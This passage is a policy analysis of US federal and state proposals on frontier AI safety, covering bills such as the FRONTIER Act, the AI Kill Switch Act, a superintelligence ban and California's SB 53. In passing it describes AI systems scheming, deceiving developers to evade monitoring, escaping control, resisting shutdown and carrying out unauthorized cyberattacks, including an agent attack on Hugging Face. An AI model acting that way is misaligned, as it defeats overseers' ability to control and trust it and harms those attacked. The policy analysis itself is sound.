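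**National-security Republicans** come closest to sharing the concerns of people who study catastrophic risk, because they worry about cyberattacks and weapons. In June 2026, after Claude Mythos, Republicans on the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill to establish the government's testing center in law and call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. But this camp has devoted much of its effort to keeping chips from China. It clashed over this with the administration, which allowed sales of Nvidia chips to China even though its action plan had called for denying adversaries advanced computing power. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute wants transparency from the big technology companies, but he also warned Mitchell that too much regulation would lose the race.

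### Three federal proposals

Two Republican senators proposed rules for frontier AI that went far beyond anything the White House suggested. On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

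The bill would require developers to participate and supply information, but it sets no standard that a model must pass and does not let the Secretary of Energy refuse a release because the results are bad. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstated this, reporting that companies could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria. On the ladder of instruments, the bill is compulsory pre-release review and falls short of licensing, but the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing. The program would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

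The program would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and "scheming", meaning that a system deceives its operators. The definition of loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would technically count. A testing office could ignore such cases, but its statistics would mean little unless it first adopted a narrower definition.

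Blackburn's bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, is much larger. She told Mitchell that the president had asked her to introduce it. In *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, an outline of an early version, her office described safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting for large frontier developers, along with preemption of state laws on the same subject. She also adopted Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program for her bill and kept it in the draft she released on 18 March 2026. That draft ran to nearly 300 pages, most of them about other matters. According to *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, 2026), it would also let people sue developers over defective AI systems, end the legal protection websites have for what users post, and declare that training on copyrighted work without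 permission is not fair use.

| | Hawley and Blumenthal | Blackburn | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of frontier models | Compulsory | Compulsory | Agencies consult developers |
| Release without taking part | Forbidden | Forbidden | No restriction |
| State laws | Untouched | Overrides state rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks (early version); keeps general laws | Overrides state regulation of AI development |
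| Developers' liability | Not covered | New federal right to sue | No state penalties for other people's misuse |

Blackburn presented her draft as the fulfillment of Trump's call for one federal rulebook. Alston & Bird, a law firm, found that it generally reflected the priorities of Trump's framework, except on copyright, liability and protections for websites. That assessment overstates the agreement on frontier AI, because Blackburn's draft would require testing before release, while the framework calls for consultation. The reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026 are voluntary, so this difference remains. It is also unclear whether her draft would create a single rulebook. In *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, Barnes & Thornburg advises companies that many state laws on transparency and bias may survive under a clause that preserves generally applicable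 law.

*The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) supports government testing but objects to sending model weights to the Department of Energy. The department suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a site that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons. A central collection of weights would be an obvious target. This is a strong objection to copying the weights but a weaker one to compulsory testing, because Hawley and Blumenthal's text lets the Energy Secretary choose what to request, and officials could test a model on the developer's own machines. The think tank also opposes compulsory testing in itself, and prefers the voluntary agreements that companies already have with the Commerce Department's center.

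### Have the populists been won over?

Supporters of frontier regulation sometimes count Hawley, Bannon and their allies as converts to the view that AI could cause a catastrophe, and there is some evidence for this. Hawley sponsored a bill that addresses whether AI might "pose existential threats to humanity", and Blackburn copied its testing program. Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, when few politicians in either party had gone that far.

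In an interview for Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, Hawley said that his views had hardened after he talked to parents whose children had been harmed after using chatbots. He also talked about workers, power bills and chatbots that challenge religious belief. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, 2025) presents the testing bill as a way to track risks to "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections". The bill's language about scheming and superintelligence may owe as much to Blumenthal, or to their staff, as to Hawley.

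Blackburn sorts her draft into protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". The testing program comes last under communities, after layoffs and electricity rates. Mitchell quotes Bannon, Allen, Hawley and Blackburn at length about their worries, and none of them mentions extinction or a loss of human control. A senator who privately feared extinction might still talk about children because voters find that easier to accept, but Hawley's other bills follow the same pattern, covering copyright, layoffs, minors' access to chatbots and research ties with China.

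The populists have added catastrophic risk to their existing case against the technology companies. By March 2026 they had proposed stricter rules on it than most Republicans would accept, but they had not shown that this risk was what motivated them. Their motives would matter in a negotiation, where lawmakers have to decide what to give up, though not to a developer that had to submit its model for testing.

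The White House framework offers parents more control over their children's use of AI, promises that data centers will not raise household electricity bills, and lets states keep their zoning powers and general consumer laws. Those concessions answer many of the populists' complaints and place little burden on frontier developers. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* reported that Republicans were still arguing about child safety, copyright and data centers a week after the framework's release. Hawley used the debate to call for a ban on AI chatbots for minors. Axios did not list the lack of any safety duty on frontier developers among the main sticking points.

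## What do Democrats and cross-party groups in Congress propose?

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national AI law that would put no new safety duties on frontier developers. From January 2027, Democrats will decide which AI bills reach a vote. They won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to a 1 December count by Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

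Democrats and cross-party groups in Congress have made proposals ranging from a duty to report accidents to a permanent ban on superintelligence, but they do not yet agree on what to pass. In early December, lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a federal law or on whether it should override state laws, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

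### Reporting and testing

Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would make developers promptly report serious safety and security incidents. According to Crowell & Moring, these include AI agents escaping control, important safeguards failing, models proving to have dangerous hacking abilities, and unsafe recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable ones with little human involvement). A company that discovered in testing that its model could break into banks would apparently have to report it, even if no one had used the model that way.

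Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, published a broader framework in July 2026. Under his SAFE AI Act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process to test and verify AI models. How much this would bind developers depends on whether they could decline the tests. Warner would also ban software meant to bypass a model's safety controls. The ban would not cover the many people who bypass those controls with just a cleverly worded request. Much of the rest of his framework covers other subjects, such as retraining workers and letting AI agents use large online platforms.

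### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They published a discussion draft in June 2026, the date Crowell & Moring gives for the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

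The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Companies in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a risk report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
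| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outsider each year to check compliance; report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside body to judge whether the safety measures are good enough, with reports at least every six months |

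Critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights, a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophe. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk.

The six-monthly assessment is the most demanding of these duties, because a developer could not pass it merely by following a weak plan. But the standard still permits large risks, because safety measures are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model expected to add $500 billion to the economy would pass even if it had a 5% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, because the expected harm is $250 billion. The assessor would also need to estimate the probability of disaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for such estimates.

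If the assessor recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. A developer that fails to respond could be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the recommendations, though the Commerce Department's regulations could require corrections in some circumstances. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

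The assessors would have strong legal protection. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an assessor only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct. An assessor could still lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

The thresholds also leave gaps. A startup that spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, because each higher tier requires revenue as well as spending. If it never released a model, it would have to give the government little beyond incident reports. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for training by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25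 in two years, and the law might not cover its developer at all.

### The emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last at most 45 days, but the Secretary could renew a final order every 90 days with a new finding each time. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Companies could pay up to $10 million a day for a violation, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

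The word "imminent" limits this power less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending catastrophic risk, not an impending catastrophe. A model that could materially help someone make a pathogen arguably presents such a risk today, even if nobody is planning an attack. Judges might read the phrase more narrowly, but unless the developer raised a constitutional claim, they could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer's first remedy would be a hearing before the Secretary, who would have to decide within 30 days and show adequate evidence for the order.

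The bill would also bar all other federal officials, including the president, from limiting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. LawAI, in a commentary on the June draft, had complained that the government was caught by surprise and improvised a heavy-handed response, with no due process for the company affected. A fixed procedure would reduce that danger, but it would not guarantee action, because the Secretary is never required to issue an order.

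### Three versions of preemption

Trahan and Obernolte's June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models. In exchange, companies with frontier models and more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The audits and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, Broadband Breakfast reported. The draft would also have made companies report when AI was a substantial factor in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

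The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft Great American AI Act within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Its co-chairs, who include Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejected any attempt to "tie the hands of states" that protect workers (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

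The draft drew opposition from both parties. On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that they warned technology companies would use the clause in court to strike down state measures. The draft's supporters included the trade groups Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council.

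In the July bill, Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the preemption clause but removed its end date. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office names California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the targets. The text is less clear, because a state could argue that duties already in force are not "new". States also could not fill the gap for the startup with no sales, because it would still count as a developer.

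The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants mandatory audits, called the July bill the strongest federal proposal so far. But in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, it asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would presumably take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. Keith reported that Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, was still attacking the June draft's three-year freeze in December. The July bill could restrict states for much longer.

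On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a third version with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that she would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

A floor would address most of the June objections but remove a main reason other lawmakers supported the bill. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, backed the June draft because she feared that fifty different state laws would let China get ahead. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the July bill's "clear, uniform" standards in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Under a floor, California could still add duties, and a developer that sells nationwide would in practice have to meet them. Schruers,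 who speaks for CCIA's technology companies, wants a consistent standard across all fifty states, which a floor would not provide.

### The shutdown bill

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials act on a risk. Lieu's bill would still add something useful, because companies need a working way to obey an emergency order.

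A switch works only on machines the developer controls, so it would not stop a copy that a thief had taken or that an AI agent had moved to someone else's servers. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile them, because the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's order the only federal means of restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Bans

Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would also impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards, and would treat a deployment that destroys civilian populations as a crime against humanity. Personal penalties could deter recklessness even where a company could never pay for the harm,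 though they may also frighten engineers who are only following orders.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban the release of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public from AI risks.

The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The criteria in Crowell & Moring's summary include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured digital or physical systems without authorization, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. None of these requires a system to be more intelligent than people. The Associated Press notes that today's models already write their companies' internal code and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. The ban would probably cover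 models already on sale if meeting one criterion were enough. If a system had to meet all of them, a developer could release one far more capable than any person, as long as people could shut it down.

The criteria are also hard to measure. An ordinary code editor accelerates AI research slightly, so someone would have to decide how much acceleration counts. Testing whether a system resists shutdown is even harder, because it might shut down during the test and resist later. However, a definition based on abilities could catch a dangerous model trained with little computation, which a limit on computation would miss.

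Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, would add a ban on recursive self-improvement to the Sanders–Casar proposal. Three other Democrats propose less strict responses to the same danger. Cantwell would have developers report unsafe cases of recursive self-improvement, Trahan would have auditors examine it, and Khanna would forbid it until safeguards exist.

### What divides Democrats

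Some Democrats want to regulate frontier AI without slowing the industry much. Peters and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia supported the Obernolte–Trahan plan from the first draft, including its limits on state laws. But members interested in innovation do not all support preemption. The Democratic House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, for example, rejected the June draft.

Scott Wiener, elected to the House from San Francisco in November, is aligned with AI safety advocates and wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator. He now proposes federal transparency duties, independently verified safety standards, fines, and protection for employees who report problems. Most of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, but the July version of that bill would displace the kind of state law Wiener is known for. His main disagreement with Peters would therefore probably concern state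 laws rather than developers' duties.

On the party's left, many members see frontier AI as part of a longer conflict with large corporations. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Associated Press that technology billionaires cannot be trusted to police themselves. Representative-elect William Lawrence of Michigan centered his campaign on opposing a local data center and also called for a pause on AI development. A pause would serve both causes. An audit might make a model safer, but it would not address the power lines and water use near Lawrence's voters, or the jobs that even a safe model could replace.

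The left cares about catastrophic risk as well as jobs and electricity. Sanders told the Senate in December that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say people cannot control. His bill is the strictest in Congress on catastrophic risk. The factions also overlap. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, co-chairs a new caucus on AI safety and wrote a bill that would make data centers above 50 megawatts report their environmental effects every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

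Even popular measures can stall. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would direct state regulators to consider making the largest data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, supported it as "a first step" but said Congress must do more. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill on a vote of 57 to 43.

### What the voters asked for

Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" to address AI policy. They cite an NBC exit poll, apparently the one in which 56% of voters called the two issues a crucial or major factor.

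This is reasonable evidence that voters want Congress to do something about AI. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the question asked about AI and data centers together. In the same election, voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centers, which suggests that many of them were thinking of data centers when they answered. The answer also does not show which policy a voter wanted, since someone who hoped a data center would bring jobs could also call the issue crucial. Showing a mandate on catastrophic risk would require a separate question about it and some sign that voters' views on it affected their votes.

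Support for regulation crosses party lines. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, as Hendrix reports. Despite the large gap, a Republican member of Congress who opposes all new rules disagrees with a majority of the party's voters. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

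Both questions are too general to distinguish fear of a catastrophe from anger about deepfakes. The Associated Press also reports that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, which is closer to what people who study catastrophic risk worry about. But people can agree with that in a survey without giving anything up, so the answers don't show how many would accept slower medical research or a smaller lead over China in return.

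### What Trump might sign

Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the AI industry, though the voluntary accord he signed with technology executives in September left room for later regulation. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might benefit from aligning their bills with the White House framework. They could then seek agreement on children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and public education, though this would do little to change the duties of frontier developers.

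The obvious bargain on frontier safety would give Republicans one set of national rules and Democrats mandatory audits. The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes close to this. If Trahan insists on a federal minimum that states can exceed, Republicans would have to accept the audits without the uniform rules, and the bill would probably need more public pressure to pass. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, thinks that pressure is growing and sees "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress.

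Congress could limit chip exports before its new members take office. In November, a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset increased support for attaching export limits to the annual defense bill. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both favored adding them, according to Lau and colleagues. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. Trump might object, since his administration approved sales of some advanced Nvidia chips to China and he pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. But he would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop the limits. The limits would constrain Chinese developers and American chipmakers but would not add any testing or reporting duties for OpenAI or Anthropic.

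A cross-party group of House members has formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. It has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write and advance bills that curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. When an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises one, members would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress.

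A caucus is an informal group without a committee's power to issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. Two committees already share jurisdiction over the FRONTIER Act. In October, Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, still had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

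## What have the American states done?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety, but Congress has not. The three states passed their laws after Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have covered models that took at least $100 million and 10^26 operations to train, and versions of them that someone else had spent at least $10 million modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers' duties would have included safety protocols, annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off any model they directly controlled, the Los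 Angeles Times reports in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), the maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

SB 1047 split the AI industry and drew criticism from prominent Democrats, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs after the legislature adopted some of the company's amendments. The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun opposed it. Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, who represent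 San Francisco and Silicon Valley in Congress, also opposed it, though Khanna now plans a much stricter federal bill. The legislature still passed SB 1047, by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing, but he had two main objections to the bill. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because a small specialized model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards however people used them, even for trivial tasks.

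The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that once a company has built a system unsafely, nobody can make users obey limits on its use, let alone make the system obey them. This argument is good for models that people can download but weaker for those that stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor requests and cut users off.

Newsom's objection to size thresholds is hard to reconcile with the bill he signed exactly a year later. If small models can be dangerous, a law should cover more models, but this bill used the same 10^26 threshold and limited its main duties to companies with large revenues. It changed the duties far more than the threshold.

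### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom enlisted a group of AI experts to advise the state. Their final report emphasized transparency and reporting, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to match, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), keeps the requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, along with a plan for a public computing cluster. It drops the requirements for annual audits and a shutdown capability, the state board to oversee developers, and the duties on companies that supply computing power. Large developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors. The deadline for most incident reports went from 72 hours to 15 days, and the maximum fine is now a flat $1 million.

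These concessions seem to have won over the governor more than the legislature. The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), almost the same margin as for SB 1047.

Frontier developers below the law's revenue threshold must also report incidents and publish a short report with each new model, but the law sets no fine if they fail to. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably not have qualified on that ground. A separate clause covers deception by a model, on much the same terms as the FRONTIER Act.

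California's SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. But the law overrides any city or county rule on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Developers also no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. Hochul had complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the act in December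 2025, just over a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, and signed the agreed amendments in March 2026.

The amended act requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a developer must report whenever it reasonably believes one has occurred. The act also creates an office, funded by fees on developers, that can issue regulations, so New York could tighten some of its rules without another vote of the legislature. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* counts this office among the act's advantages over the California law.

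Illinois went further and required annual outside audits of large developers. Advocates had wanted the same in California and New York but failed to get it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists both chambers' Republican leaders, John Curran and Tony McCombie, among its sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*.

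The bill's sponsors made concessions. The Daily Herald reported that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others by clarifying who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also delayed the audits until 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all of them. This weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier safety. A company can satisfy California's 15-day deadline by meeting New York's 72-hour one, and can follow essentially one framework everywhere. The audit adds cost but does not conflict with the other two laws.

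### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a commission to write safety standards, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but legislators removed that provision on 24 August. The weaker bill then passed the Senate 37 to 0, and the Assembly 67 to 6 according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

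The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, still opposed the bill. The alliance thought it premature to certify auditors before deciding what they should check. It also warned that audits would become compulsory in practice, because the bill makes an audit relevant evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. That is plausible, because the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves open what a court may infer from a missing audit, although failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. Dean Ball's plan for private regulators would give developers who join much more, by protecting them from many lawsuits.

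On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring much of the work on both laws forward to 2027. He also asked for advice by mid-November on placing auditors inside AI companies, on a government-verified "kill switch", and on making companies report losses of control, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required annual audits and included a shutdown requirement. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide what to do with the advice.

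| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency report with each model; incident reports within 15 days. Large developers also publish and follow a safety framework and report on risks from internal use | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
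| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same framework and transparency reports as California; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers; heavier duties for large ones | Framework, transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours; yearly outside audit of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
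| SB 813 (California) | Auditors who want a state designation | Show expertise and independence; report to the state each year | No fine; the state may withdraw the designation | 1 January 2027; state criteria due by 1 January 2028, since moved to May 2027 |
| AB 1405 (California) | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law on AI | Register, stay independent of the client and sign a report | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

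### Bills that did not survive

In 2026, Doug Fiefia withdrew his Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports, as Keith reported. It would also have protected employees who disclose problems. The White House's letter opposing the bill may well be why he withdrew it, though bills also fail for lack of time or votes.

According to Platformer, Axios reported in April 2026 that Trump officials were also pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on safety and transparency. The report suggests that the administration's objections went beyond the wording of one bill. It also shows that Republicans in at least three states, including Utah, had taken up frontier safety before the White House intervened.

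Colorado is the clearest case of a state that retreated, but its 2024 law, the Colorado AI Act, concerned discrimination by algorithms, for example in hiring, not catastrophic risk. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Alan Butler's group, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. Those tests were for bias, so the change is weak evidence of whether Colorado would accept a law like SB 53.

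### The federal counter-moves

Colorado changed its law while facing lawsuits from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and from the Justice Department. Trump had told the department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. Butler objects that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, but the department can ask a judge to strike down one that violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. It would have to identify the violation, which is difficult while there is no federal AI law for the states to contradict.

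No court had ruled on the Colorado suits when the state replaced its act, so the department has no precedent to use against California or New York. The suits may still have worked as pressure, since a state that expects a long and expensive case might amend its law even if it thinks it would win.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Colorado had replaced its act seven weeks before the vote.

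EPIC replied in its comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Congress can give an agency power to make binding rules that override state ones, but in a policy statement an agency normally just explains how it reads the law, and judges need not agree. The preemption theory would be especially hard to apply to SB 53, because there is no federal regulatory scheme for catastrophic AI risk. In late November the statement was still a proposal.

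### Does party control predict a state's position?

Democrats controlled the governor's office and the legislature in all three states that passed frontier safety laws. Such laws are therefore associated with Democratic control, but three states are a small sample, and most states that Democrats control have no such law.

A governor's party is a poor guide to how strict they will be on AI. Among Democrats, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul cut New York's fines by 90%, and Polis signed a bill scaling back Colorado's AI law. But Ned Lamont of Connecticut, also a Democrat, signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it, Broadband Breakfast reported.

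It is also a poor guide to Republican legislators. In Illinois, no House member of either party voted against mandatory audits, and the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) presents the law as a clear safeguard for the public. These Republicans are in the minority, so they could share the credit for a popular bill that would have passed without them. Fiefia and his counterparts in Nebraska and Tennessee had more to lose because they were defying a president of their own party. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill next session, and Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits.

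## What do AI companies and investors ask for?

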